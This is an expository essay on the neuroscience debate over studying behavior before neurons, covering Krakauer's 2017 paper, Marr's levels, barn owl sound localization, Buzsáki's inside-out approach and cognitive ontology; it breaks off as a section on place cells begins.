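# Replies to the claim that neuroscience must study behavior before it records from neurons

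## What does the behavior-first argument claim?

Much of neuroscience concerns how brains produce behavior, such as how an owl catches a mouse in the dark or how a person reaches for a glass without knocking it over. Researchers can study such a question by varying the animal's task and working out from its successes and errors what procedure it follows. They can also measure and alter the activity of cells in its brain. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued that the behavioral work should usually come first. John Krakauer, the lead author, is a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how people learn movements. The behavior-first argument is partly a complaint about priorities. New tools had given researchers very fine control over neurons, and Krakauer and his colleagues thought the study of behavior had become an afterthought in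 papers focused on technique.

### Recording, circuits and intervention

Neurons signal mostly with electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Neural recording means measuring this activity without deliberately changing it, for instance with a fine electrode placed beside a cell. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out a function. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

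An intervention goes further than a recording because the researcher changes one part of the system to see what happens to the rest. Optogenetics is the best-known modern method. Researchers give a chosen type of neuron a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch those neurons on or off while the animal moves about. They call the neurons necessary for grooming if the animal stops grooming when they are silenced, and sufficient if it starts grooming when they are activated.

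The hope that such measurements would explain behavior is much older than optogenetics. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of David Marr's *Vision* (1982), describes how it took hold. In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow studied cells in the frog's retina that fired vigorously when he moved a small black disc back and forth. A frog that sees such a disc turns and snaps at it. By 1972 Barlow was arguing that describing what single nerve cells transmit and respond to is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Marr had shared the excitement. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a memory for motor skills. The theory later disappointed him because, even if it was correct, it didn't help anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm.

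### Marr's three levels

Marr decided that the missing piece was an account of the problem the neurons solve. He proposed that fully understanding any information-processing device requires descriptions at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The level of computation covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr gives reasons why it should add rather than multiply. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately should change the total. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The level of algorithm covers how the device represents the numbers and what steps it takes. For example, it might use Arabic numerals, start with the right-hand digits and carry when a column exceeds nine. The level of implementation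 covers the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr thought that a researcher will understand an algorithm more readily by studying the problem than by studying the hardware, and he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Krakauer and colleagues adopt both the levels and the comparison, but they quote the comparison as a remark about "understanding neurons", where Marr had written "studying only neurons". The word "only" matters because Marr was warning against neglecting the other levels, which does not rule out starting with neurons.

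Another part of Marr's chapter supports the behavior-first argument less well. Marr held that psychophysics, which measures how perception varies with the stimulus, only describes its subjects, just as neurophysiology only describes its cells. Neither explains anything without a theory of the task. Krakauer and colleagues write that behavioral work provides understanding while neural interventions test causality, but on Marr's terms this contrast holds only for behavioral work based on a theory. They more or less accept this, since they recommend task analysis "aided by theory".

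### Behavior and stimulus response

Krakauer and colleagues use the word "behavior" more narrowly than most people do. Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology (the study of animals' natural behavior), defined it in 1955 as all the movements that an intact animal makes. A 2009 survey of working biologists produced a definition based on the coordinated responses of whole organisms to internal or external stimuli. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this too broad, because an animal is always responding to something. They would use the word only after a researcher has found out what the animal does to survive in its native habitat. For example, it is a behavior when rodents run from a diving hawk but ignore birds of similar size that fly straight over. They call a reaction a stimulus response if an experimenter elicits it without knowing whether it has any place in the animal's life.

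A laboratory task unlike anything the animal normally does may produce patterns of neural activity that never occur outside the laboratory. If so, the experimenter will have found a circuit that serves only that task. The proposed remedy is to study the freely moving animal first. Larval zebrafish, for example, hunt single-celled prey and turn both eyes inward only when they detect it. Because researchers learned this from freely swimming fish, they can now fix a fish in agar, show it artificial prey on a small screen, and judge from its eye movements whether the simulation works.

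Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, answers the 2017 paper directly and rejects the habitat test. Robert Froemke, a neuroscientist at New York University, points out that humans and mice are generalists who adapt to wherever they live, and he suggests that the common laboratory mouse's native habitat is now the animal house. As a counterexample, he cites a 1998 study in which Hofman and colleagues fitted four adults with silicone ear molds that changed how the outer ear filters sound. The subjects at first lost much of their ability to judge the height of a sound's source, but recovered it over several weeks of ordinary life. When the molds were removed after six weeks, the subjects had no new deficit, which indicates that the brain can hold more than one map of auditory space. Because the molds were artificial, the example seriously weakens the case for the habitat test as a condition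 on useful research, although Krakauer and colleagues had themselves allowed that any perturbation of an animal can open a productive line of inquiry. The case for putting behavioral work first still stands, because Hofman and colleagues made their discovery through careful behavioral testing.

### Sound localization in the barn owl

The clearest of the four cases that Krakauer and colleagues offer for their argument also comes from hearing. A barn owl hunting in darkness has to tell from sound alone how far to the left or right its prey is. One cue is that a sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left.

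The size of this difference follows from simple geometry. Suppose that the source is far enough away for its wavefronts to reach the head as parallel straight lines. Let *d* be the distance between the ears, *c* the speed of sound and *θ* the angle of the source away from straight ahead. When a wavefront touches the nearer ear, it still has some distance to cover before it touches the farther one. That remaining path, the wavefront and the line joining the ears form a right triangle. The line joining the ears is the hypotenuse, and the remaining path is the side opposite the angle *θ*, so its length is *d* sin *θ*. Dividing by the speed of sound gives the time difference:

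Δ*t* = *d* sin *θ* / *c*

If the ears are roughly 5 cm apart and sound travels at 343 metres per second, sound from a source 30 degrees to the right reaches the left ear 0.05 × 0.5 / 343 seconds, or about 73 microseconds, after the right. The delay is largest, at about 146 microseconds, when the source is directly to one side. This formula ignores the way sound bends around the head. Even the largest delay is much shorter than a single nerve pulse, so it is far from obvious how neurons could measure it.

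In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a model of how the brain could use the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears to find its direction. The model combines delay lines, which are fibers that take a known time to carry a signal, with coincidence detectors, which are cells that respond strongly only when signals from both ears arrive together. The detectors form a row, with the fiber from the left ear entering at the left end and the fiber from the right ear entering at the right. Suppose a signal takes 146 microseconds to travel the whole row. If the sound comes from straight ahead, both signals enter at the same moment and meet in the middle. If it comes from 30 degrees to the right, the signal from the right ear enters 73 microseconds earlier and covers half the row before the other signal enters. They then meet halfway along the remaining half, a quarter of the row from the left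 end. If the sound comes from directly to the right, they meet at the left end. Each direction in front of the animal has its own place in the row, so the brain can read direction from which detector is most active, and no cell has to measure time.

Over the following decades, experimenters looked for these parts in barn owls and, as Krakauer and colleagues report, largely confirmed the predictions. The case fits Marr's scheme well. The computation is finding a direction from auditory cues, the algorithm is delay plus coincidence, and the implementation is a particular set of cell groups in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that recording, staining and anatomy would have produced this account without the theory. Their doubt makes sense, because an investigator who had never thought about time differences would find fibers of graded length and cells that respond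 to both ears, but would not know that the animal needs a delay and so would have no reason to see a fiber's length as a way of producing one.

This is still an untested judgement about what might have happened. The example also supports a slightly different claim from the one in the paper's title. Jeffress's theory came before the recordings, and its delay lines and coincidence detectors already partly describe a circuit. The owl example is therefore good evidence for having a hypothesis about the algorithm before recording, but weaker evidence that the hypothesis must come from a fine-grained analysis of owl behavior.

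Researchers later found that mammals such as gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit. Krakauer and colleagues take this as another reason to begin with the problem, since a circuit diagram from one species would not have applied to the other. But a description of the problem would not have shown that the two species solve it differently. Krakauer and colleagues themselves write that the layout of the owl's cell groups favors Jeffress's algorithm over other procedures, which means neural evidence can help determine which algorithm an animal uses.

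### The paper's three arguments

The general case rests on three arguments. The gerbil example belongs to the first one Krakauer and colleagues give, that neural activity and behavior do not match one to one. Different circuits, or different settings of one circuit, can produce the same behavior (biologists call this degeneracy), and a single pattern of activity can serve several behaviors. Many patterns that brain tissue can produce may never occur in a behaving animal. Someone who starts with neural data therefore cannot tell which patterns deserve attention. Krakauer and colleagues mention the roundworm, whose behavior is still only partly understood even though its connectome is complete. Their fullest example is motor learning. People gradually correct their reaching movements when an experimenter disturbs them. Behavioral experiments showed that this improvement, which can look like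 a single error-correcting process in the cerebellum, combines learning from errors, learning from reward, and conscious strategy, in proportions that vary with the instructions and the feedback. A perfect account of the cerebellar circuit would therefore cover only part of what the person is doing.

The authors also argue that a neural result acquires meaning only through concepts from the study of behavior. Following the philosopher William Bechtel, they define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization. The parts do different things from the whole, so describing the whole takes words that do not apply to the parts. The word "beating," for example, describes a heart cell but not its ion channels. The authors also give an example from outside neuroscience. A computer simulation can reproduce a flock if each simulated bird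 follows a few simple rules, and nobody would discover one of them, steering toward the average heading of its neighbors, by dissecting a bird. The authors criticize mirror neuron researchers for crediting cells with understanding another animal's action before anyone had tested whether the monkey understood it.

The last argument is about the verbs neuroscientists use to report their results. If silencing a circuit abolishes a behavior and activating the circuit produces it, the experimenters may write that the circuit "underlies", "mediates", "regulates" or "encodes" the behavior. Krakauer and colleagues call these filler verbs, adapting a term from the philosopher Carl Craver. They make the sentence sound like an explanation when it only repeats that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behavior. To test whether anything more is known, Krakauer and colleagues ask whether the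 finding would help someone instruct a robot to do the same thing, which is close to Marr's complaint about the mechanical arm. They also cite a study in which standard neuroscience methods, applied to a simulated microprocessor, failed to reveal how the chip works.

The behavior-first authors use slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease to illustrate what they think is missing. The loss of dopamine, a chemical messenger, causes the slowness, and medication that raises dopamine partly reverses it for a time. Neither fact explains why less dopamine slows movement. In 2007 Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer proposed, based on behavioral experiments, that patients have less implicit motivation to move fast because the disease skews how they weigh effort against accuracy. Experiments of similar design in mice then identified cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose activity tracks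 the vigor of movement, and suppressing those cells with light reduced vigor. The behavior-first authors accept the mouse work, which was an ordinary causal intervention, but they hold that its full interpretation depends on the idea that came from the patient experiments.

### Order, interpretation and explanation

These arguments support three claims that are easy to confuse. The claim about order is that behavioral work should be done before neural work. The claim about interpretation is that researchers can understand neural results only with concepts drawn from behavioral work. The claim about explanation is that showing that a circuit causes a behavior does not explain how the animal produces it. Krakauer and colleagues come close to separating order from interpretation when they draw two lessons from their four cases, one about how to design neural experiments and the other about the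 vocabulary in which to explain the results.

Each claim could be false even if the others were true. A laboratory might record from neurons for ten years, notice something odd, and only then run the behavioral experiments that make sense of it. That history would count against the claim about order, but it is what we would expect if the claim about interpretation were true. Someone could also accept that causing a behavior differs from explaining it and still think that recordings are a fine place to start.

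The claim about order also depends on what counts as behavioral work. Krakauer and colleagues say that behavioral work must be as fine-grained as the neural work, so they plainly want more than everyday knowledge, such as knowing that owls hear before recording from an owl's auditory system. If everyday knowledge were enough, nearly all neuroscience would already meet the requirement. Under the stricter requirement, cases can count against the claim.

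The number of counterexamples needed to refute the claim depends on which version of it is used. According to the abstract, the neural side is "best investigated after" the behavioral side "in most cases". Near the end, behavioral research is described as "for the most part, epistemologically prior", a phrase that could be about justification rather than the order in which research is done. A few counterexamples would not refute either statement. One clear counterexample would refute the closing sentence, which holds that nobody can properly explain how the brain produces a behavior "without first allowing for independent detailed study" of that behavior. The fairest reading treats the closing sentence as emphasis and the hedged version, which appears more than once, as the paper's actual claim.

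The hedged version also lets neural findings inform the study of behavior. The authors describe behavioral experiments as often a necessary first step, after which behavioral and neural work can inform each other in a loop. In their diagram of Marr's levels, findings about implementation feed back to the algorithm. They therefore already accept that neural data can correct a theory of behavior, and a critic who gives an example of this does not contradict them. A counterexample would need neural data that came before any detailed behavioral analysis and pointed to the right one.

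### Krakauer's position in 2026

Krakauer discussed the paper again in April 2026 on a podcast, The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2026). According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*, a rough text that neither he nor the show has revised, he now presents the order as a matter of convenience, because it is often easier to work out the algorithm from behavior and then look for its neural counterpart. In his own field, for example, a model with a learning rate and a retention factor can predict how people improve at a task, and experimenters can then look for those two specific quantities in the brain. He adds that neuroscience has few good examples of someone investigating the tissue first and recovering the algorithm from it.

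He also describes a use for neural data that the 2017 paper left mostly implicit. Behavioral analysis may leave two candidate algorithms for locating a sound, and researchers can then use recordings to choose between them. He compares a connectome to a library, which is very useful to a researcher who arrives with a question. To people who say that patterns of wiring give them hypotheses, he answers that this may be so, but that he is not fully convinced. His position is much milder than the closing sentence of the 2017 paper.

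He has not softened his view on explanation. Anyone can see from a diagram of sensory fibers and motor neurons why the knee jerks when a doctor taps it, but he doubts that any such diagram will ever show why a person understands the word "justice". He thinks researchers may have to settle for knowing which parts of the brain must be intact for that kind of behavior, and look to psychology for the explanation. He mentions in passing that large AI models are a new subject for both psychology and neuroscience.

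### Which replies are aimed at which claim

The most direct challenge to the claim about order is that neural data can suggest which behavior or algorithm to look for. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) call an understanding of task and behavior "critical but not enough" in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, which has a broader subject than the 2017 paper. They credit recordings from dopamine neurons with helping to show that the brain uses temporal-difference learning, a procedure that updates predictions of reward as new information comes in. Froemke also challenges the claim about order. He argues that the four cases in the 2017 paper succeeded because each had a computational theory to guide it, and that most behaviors have none. He adds that such a theory may become possible only after experimenters have pushed animals to their limits under highly artificial conditions.

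The proposal to study behavior and mechanism together from the start is also about the order of research. Badre, Frank and Moore argued for an "interactionist" neuroscience in 2015, but Krakauer and colleagues cite them in support of the point that it is very hard to infer a system's behavior from its lower-level properties alone.

György Buzsáki's inside-out approach challenges the claim about interpretation. He proposes starting with patterns of brain activity and deriving the terms for behavior from them. He wrote the essay describing this approach in 2001, long before the 2017 paper, but it appeared in print only in 2020.

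The claim about explanation faces the objection that neuroscience should seek causal knowledge, which requires intervention. The philosopher John Bickle is the best-known defender of this objection. His 2015 and 2016 papers also came before *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, in which Krakauer and colleagues cite both. They reject his view that molecular biology should be the model for understanding in neuroscience, and note that even he concedes Marr's point that a description of neurons is not yet an explanation.

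## Should the terms for behavior come from psychology or from the brain?

If researchers can make sense of neural results only with concepts from the study of behavior, those concepts need to be sound. György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University, thinks many of them are not. He first made the case in an essay that a journal invited in 2001 and then rejected. Nearly two decades later, he submitted the same essay to the journal eNeuro as an experiment, and three of the four referees asked only for minor revisions. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020) is the unchanged essay with a new preface.

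In the preface, Buzsáki cites *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* among works by people "perhaps thinking along similar lines", and he does not attack its behavior-first argument. The shared worry is that the same word can be used both to name something people do and to explain why they do it. For example, someone may say that people remember because they have memory and then, when asked what memory is, answer that people remember.

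### Words older than neuroscience

According to Buzsáki, a typical experiment begins with a word such as "attention", "volition" or "emotion". The experimenter assumes the word names something real and looks for brain activity that varies with it. But most of these words came from philosophy and psychology before neuroscience existed, and nothing guarantees that each one matches a distinct mechanism. The search cannot reveal a mismatch, because the experimenter treats whatever activity turns up as the word's correlate. This is a fair description of the field, and Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives much the same account of its standard framework, in which categories like attention and memory are real kinds that explain behavior and exist as neural activity.

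Buzsáki illustrates the problem with an invented experiment on greediness. Suppose people follow instructions designed to make them act greedily, and a scanner shows changes in three brain areas. If one is the prefrontal cortex, the experimenters can say they have confirmed its role in complex behavior. If all three are deeper in the brain, the surprise makes the result more publishable. But greedy behavior may also have changed the subjects' heart rate or breathing, and those changes may have produced the signal. The signal might also reflect inputs to the three areas rather than their own activity. Better experiments could fix these faults, but a rival laboratory could still say that the task measured avarice, selfishness or meanness. No measurement could settle the dispute, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what "greed" meant.

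Buzsáki also argues that the cortex has too few parts for the many functions researchers try to locate in it. It has perhaps a dozen systems, or 52 areas on the usual anatomical map, while recent papers had looked for the seat of humor, combat, religious belief, moral judgment and much else. He thinks the resulting maps may be little better than those of Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, who assigned mental faculties to regions of the brain in the early nineteenth century. This argument works only against the idea that each function has its own area. Twelve systems, each either engaged or not, allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, enough for a great many functions.

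### The dispute over theta

Buzsáki takes an example from his own career. The hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory and navigation, produces a rhythm called theta, in which electrical activity rises and falls several times a second. Endre Grastyán, Buzsáki's mentor, worked with cats and tied theta to the orienting response, an animal's turn toward something new. Others proposed attention, perception or working memory. In 1969 Case Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, claimed that theta accompanies voluntary movement. His camp was therefore linking theta to action, while the other camp linked it to taking in information about the world.

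As Grastyán's student, Buzsáki tried hard to refute Vanderwolf. But whenever he and others tried to show theta in an animal that was not moving, critics replied that the animal was planning to move. Nobody could define planning in terms of neurons, so the argument could not be settled. Buzsáki later joined Vanderwolf's laboratory and found that almost every term in psychology had by then been proposed as the meaning of theta. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had not agreed on an answer.

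He did find that most of the proposed terms describe preparatory behavior, in which an animal is working toward something. Theta is absent when the animal grooms, eats, drinks or sits still, which he groups as consummatory behavior. He concluded that a rhythm probably marks a broad class of behaviors and lets neurons carry out the computations that particular actions require.

The same division had already settled a different argument for Buzsáki when he was a graduate student in the 1970s. He recounts this in Brain Inspired's *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel (Archive BI 84)* (2026), a 2020 podcast debate that the show re-released in July 2026. If an experimenter repeatedly shows a rat a lever and then delivers food whatever the rat does, the rat still starts pressing the lever. Pigeons peck at a light in the same way. Researchers disagreed about whether the animal mistakes the signal for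 food, which would make the behavior consummatory, or has adopted the signal as a new goal, which would make it preparatory. Buzsáki recorded from the hippocampus, saw theta every time, and within an hour considered the question settled. The result persuaded him to stop cataloguing behavior and start recording from the brain.

He told the story from memory and gave no data, but it is a good example of a recording that settles a question about behavior that observation alone could not. Adolfi mentions the same story in *How does cognitive neuroscience make progress?* when he warns against the illusion that we can observe the brain independently and without bias. The warning is justified, because theta could classify pecking only after people had watched many animals and noted which activities theta accompanied.

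### Buzsáki's alternative

In 2001 he proposed to start with the brain and define the terms for behavior from there. The tool was to be the simultaneous recording of many neurons. Each neuron's activity depends on the neurons that connect to it, so a researcher who records enough of them should be able to predict when any one cell will fire. The researcher can also try to predict the same cell from something the animal does, such as where it is standing. Let *A*ₙ be the accuracy of the prediction from the other neurons and *A*ᵦ the accuracy of the prediction from behavior. The error in the behavioral description is then

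*E* = *A*ₙ − *A*ᵦ

Suppose the other neurons account for 80 percent of the variation in a cell's firing. If the animal's position accounts for 75 percent, the cell is tracking little besides position. If position accounts for only 30 percent, something else matters too, perhaps a smell or the animal's past experience. Laboratories could compare such figures without first agreeing on how to define their terms, and Buzsáki hoped that an objective vocabulary would follow.

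The measure would be useful for grading a vocabulary, but it could not produce one by itself. A large error means that the description leaves something out, but somebody still has to suggest smell and measure it before the error can shrink. The measure also depends on the assumption that whatever neurons share with one another is related to behavior, which Buzsáki himself no longer seems to believe. In his 2022 Scientific American article, *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World*, he says that most of neurons' activity sustains the brain's own changing states. If so, the error could stay large even when the description of the behavior is perfect.

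In his 2020 preface, Buzsáki writes that he had correctly identified the problem in 2001 but failed to provide the right strategy. He accepts the referees' point that it is a mistake to set methods against theory, and agrees that technology cannot rescue the field and that observations need theories to organize them. He still defends his early call for large-scale recording, and maintains that when a dominant model runs into problems, alternatives often come from studying the physical details of what it is supposed to explain.

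What György Buzsáki now calls the inside-out approach is partly a theory of the brain. He argues that the brain generates a huge stock of activity patterns before it has any use for them, and that learning is mostly a matter of matching these patterns to events. A pattern gains meaning when the action it leads to turns out well. In his example from Scientific American, an infant happens to say "te-te", a parent hands over the teddy bear, and the sound comes to mean the bear. He rejects the "outside-in" view, in which the brain begins as a blank slate, receives signals from the world, interprets them and then decides what to do.

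Action matters so much in this theory because the input to a neuron in the visual system doesn't indicate what caused it. When the brain moves the eyes, it also sends a copy of the command, called a corollary discharge, to its sensory areas, which can then distinguish movement of the eyes from movement in the world. If a reader closes one eye and gently presses the side of the other with a fingertip, the page appears to jump, but it appears still when the eye moves normally.

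The theory could be right even if starting with the brain is a poor way to do research. Adolfi makes this distinction, explaining that he and Poeppel were criticizing Buzsáki's account of how neuroscience makes progress, not a particular view of the brain.

Buzsáki's best evidence that neural data can reform psychological categories is an experiment that he and Eva Pastalkova published in 2008. To get water, their rats had to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze. Before each run, the rat had to spend 15 seconds in a running wheel, so it had to remember which arm it had visited last. Many hippocampal neurons are called place cells because they fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Buzsáki and Pastalkova reasoned that if these cells simply represent places, a few of them should fire continuously while the rat runs in the wheel, since it stays in one place. None of the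 hundreds of neurons they recorded did so. Many fired briefly, in a sequence that differed depending on which arm the rat was going to choose. The researchers could predict the choice as soon as the rat entered the wheel. In Scientific American, Buzsáki concludes that the same cells could equally well be called memory cells or planning cells.

This finding challenges the old divisions between navigation, memory and planning, which textbooks treat in separate chapters. It also depended heavily on the design of the task. The wheel removed landmarks that might have guided the rat, and the alternation rule gave it a reason to remember and plan. In the theta dispute, "planning" had been an excuse that no observation could test, but in this task researchers could check it against whether the rat went left or right a few seconds later.

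### Poeppel and Adolfi's reply

David Poeppel, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, and Federico Adolfi, then a doctoral student, replied in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (2020), in the same issue of eNeuro. They agree that a lot of research on brain and behavior is bad and that people have too often mistaken the location of an activity for an explanation. They object that Buzsáki blames psychology for the faults of everyday language. Working psychologists take ordinary concepts apart and test the pieces. Researchers on spoken language, for example, use phonemes, syllables, morphemes and intonation contours, and they can support these units with evidence from comparisons between languages, children learning to speak and people with brain injuries.

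This objection applies better to greediness than to theta. Working memory and stimulus matching are terms from laboratory psychology, and they did no better than everyday terms at describing what theta accompanies. Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist who sent a recorded question to the Brain Inspired debate, cited an estimate by the psychologist Russell Poldrack that about 80 percent of the psychological terms in use today existed in 1800. Cisek argued that psychologists have divided the old categories into smaller ones without changing the overall scheme. Poeppel answered that the finer analysis is real progress, but granted that an approach closer to Buzsáki's might produce a different scheme and that only evidence could decide.

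Poeppel and Adolfi also accuse Buzsáki of ranking neural evidence above behavioral evidence without saying why. He treats a psychological term as doubtful until someone finds its mechanism, but he doesn't hold the terms of neuroscience to the same standard. Poeppel raised this in the debate by asking whether the single neuron is the brain's basic unit, since that unit might turn out to be a small group of cells.

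Buzsáki's reason was that researchers need to check their observations against independent ones, because otherwise they are counting the same evidence twice. That is a good argument for wanting neural evidence as well as behavioral evidence, but not for ranking neural evidence higher, because behavioral evidence is just as independent when the term in doubt comes from neuroscience. The history of biology is also evidence against a fixed ranking. In his 2019 book *The Brain from Inside Out*, Buzsáki notes that the discovery of DNA did away with "élan vital", the special force that supposedly made living things grow. Poeppel and Adolfi reply, quoting Richard Dawkins, that biologists had worked out the main principles of genetics from external evidence long before anyone knew the structure of a gene.

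They charge that Buzsáki's own explanations are "implementation sandwiches", in which a description of neurons sits between two descriptions of behavior. In one passage, he introduces a "good-enough" brain that acts quickly, describes the highly active neurons and strong connections that make it up, and then says that it judges events efficiently but not very precisely. They find the same pattern in his account of sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of hippocampal activity. The pattern shows that he relies on psychological language to tell readers what his findings mean. It is weaker evidence about how he made the findings, since a scientist can discover something before finding familiar words for it.

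### Two questions about mechanisms

To examine how discoveries are made, Poeppel and Adolfi compare two questions. A researcher who asks "What is a mechanism for X?" starts with something an animal can do, such as the barn owl's ability to locate prey by sound. A researcher who asks "What is Y a mechanism for?" starts with a neural property, such as the graded lengths of certain fibers in the owl's auditory system.

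Poeppel and Adolfi think that the question about Y rarely arises in this pure form. A brain has countless measurable properties, and nobody would map the lengths of these fibers and the delays they cause without already suspecting that timing mattered. That suspicion comes from a candidate function or from other knowledge about the animal. They describe research as abduction, in which scientists use observations and background knowledge to propose several explanations and then choose the best one.

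Supporters of studying behavior first do not rule out starting with the brain, and Buzsáki gave a good example of doing so in the Brain Inspired debate. He and others had studied brain rhythms, including how rhythms of different speeds link up, without language in mind. Poeppel and other researchers later used these rhythms to explain how listeners divide continuous speech into usable pieces. So it is possible to study a brain mechanism in detail before anyone knows what it is for. Poeppel replied that the rhythms were useful because speech researchers already knew that listeners had to solve this problem. He also pointed to behavioral evidence from Oded Ghitza at Boston University, whose listeners stopped understanding speech when he removed its rhythmic cues and understood it again when he put such cues back. In this case, research on language identified the function of a mechanism that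 brain research had found.

Buzsáki and Poeppel ended the debate closer in their views than their papers suggest. In another recorded question, John Krakauer challenged Buzsáki to take a sentence from his book about how people imagine tools before making them, and rewrite it using only the language of neurons and circuits. Buzsáki didn't try. He said it would be naive to expect cognitive terms to come out of the brain by themselves, agreed that investigators always bring preconceptions, and apologized if his old essay had suggested otherwise. He also said he doesn't necessarily need new words if neuroscientists can define the old ones better. Poeppel said that psychological concepts are hypotheses about the parts of the mind, which neural evidence may help to overturn, and he fully accepted Buzsáki's idea that much of the brain's activity is organized before experience. They still disagreed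 about how to settle disputes, because Buzsáki wanted brain mechanisms to ultimately decide them and Poeppel wanted neural, behavioral and computational evidence to count equally.

### Can neural mechanisms arbitrate?

Philosophers and neuroscientists now call this question "cognitive ontology": which mental capacities exist, and where does one end and another begin? One popular strategy takes the answer from the brain, as Buzsáki wants. On this strategy, two tasks measure the same capacity if they engage the same neural mechanism, and psychologists should split the category if they engage different ones. For example, a 2009 study found that remembering a list of words and remembering a childhood experience activate partly different brain regions, although researchers routinely used both as tests of memory.

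Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, argue that this strategy is circular. They first point out that it is hard to know what a task measures. Psychologists use both the stop-signal task and the Simon task, for example, to measure response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a face, unless a signal tells them not to. In the Simon task, people may have to press a button on the left in response to something that appears on the right, which slows them down. But nobody can observe response inhibition apart from such tasks, so the belief that both measure it rests largely on intuition. The obvious next step is to check whether they engage the same brain mechanism.

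That check requires a decision about what counts as the same. No two brains are physically identical, and a single brain changes from moment to moment, so a researcher has to ignore some differences. Suppose the brain uses expectations to interpret a noisy picture. It might suppress the signals it expected and pass on only the errors, or it might strengthen the expected signals relative to the alternatives. These are one mechanism if described coarsely, as using prediction to improve perception, but two if described in more detail. To choose between the descriptions, the researcher has to ask which capacity needs explaining.

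It is also unclear where a mechanism stops. An electromagnet attracts nothing without its power source, but one can reasonably call the source either part of the magnet or a background condition. Brain imaging researchers usually handle this problem by comparing activity during a task with activity during rest or a control task. But their choice of tasks then helps determine what belongs to the mechanism, so the comparison doesn't solve the problem.

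Francken and colleagues think researchers can make progress despite the circle by returning to the beginning with better tasks. In 2012, Kok and colleagues trained people to expect certain visual patterns after certain sounds, and their results favored the mechanism that strengthens expected signals. The study of temperature went through similar rounds. Investigators started from the feeling of warmth and later used instruments to go far beyond it. Francken and colleagues do think the circle rules out a reform of psychology that runs only from the brain upward, and they cite the 2017 paper with approval on this point.

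This is the best reply to Buzsáki's proposal that brain mechanisms should be the arbiter, because it holds even if every neural measurement is perfect. It still allows the existing categories to change in each round. More recent work also tends to give neural evidence an important but limited role. *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology* compares human syntax with birdsong, which develop in strikingly similar ways. It treats neural mechanisms as necessary but not sufficient, because learning and the environment also shape a capacity. *Language and/or memory* applies the three problems to the question of whether language and memory are separate domains. *How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes organizing the categories around tasks. It adds that capacities and brain areas have a many-to-many relationship, so neural data seldom pick out one capacity.

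### What the inside-out approach damages

Buzsáki's argument does not weaken the claim about explanation. His greediness experiment even supports it, since he complains that showing the "involvement" of a brain area should not be enough for a serious publication, which is similar to what Krakauer and his colleagues say about filler verbs. His argument weakens the claim about order only slightly, because he now accepts that researchers always start with ideas about function.

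The running-wheel experiment undermines the claim about interpretation, but only in its strict form. If neural results made sense only through concepts that behavioral research had already fixed, the experiment could not have cast doubt on the distinction between place cells and memory cells. Neural findings can merge or split concepts. A milder version of the claim, in which behavioral research supplies the first concepts and the tasks for testing them, is consistent with everything Buzsáki has shown. It is also consistent with the 2017 paper, which calls for concepts based on careful study and criticizes researchers who credit neurons with "understanding" on the basis of a familiar word.

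Doubt about inherited terms is a poor reason to start with the brain, because better behavioral work can often correct them without any recording. In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, until investigators found from his behavior that he was watching for small, unconscious movements of the questioner's head. The theta dispute also needed a way to tell an animal that was planning from one that was just sitting still, and a well-designed task can provide that.

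Recordings are necessary when two behaviors look unrelated but may share a mechanism. In the Brain Inspired debate, Buzsáki suggested that attention is a form of gain, an adjustment in how strongly neurons respond to their inputs, and that the brain adjusts gain in the same way when an animal runs faster. He thinks attention may be an internal version of running speed. If he is right, psychologists have a reason to group running and attention together, a connection that no description of either behavior would have led them to make. Testing the idea still requires measuring how fast an animal runs and giving it a task that demands attention.

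## Have neural data led to hypotheses about behavior that held up?

Buzsáki's idea that attention is an internal version of running speed is a hypothesis about behavior that came from work on the brain. If such hypotheses often turn out to be right, neural data can serve some of the purposes for which Krakauer and colleagues rely on behavioral analysis, and the claim that neuroscientists must study behavior first becomes much weaker.

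Successes are easy to overcount, however. A researcher who already suspects that rats plan their routes may record from a rat's brain, find activity that fits, and describe the result as if the recording had suggested planning. A case should therefore count in favor of the reply only if the neural finding came before the hypothesis, the hypothesis was one that nobody had already proposed from observing or testing animals, and a later experiment supported it by measuring behavior rather than more neural activity. These conditions are fairly generous, because they allow researchers to know a great deal about an animal's behavior before they start.

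### Place cells and the water maze

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky of University College London reported the first place cells, which they found by recording from the hippocampus of rats free to move around a platform. In their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel built on these cells a theory that the hippocampus holds a map of the animal's surroundings.

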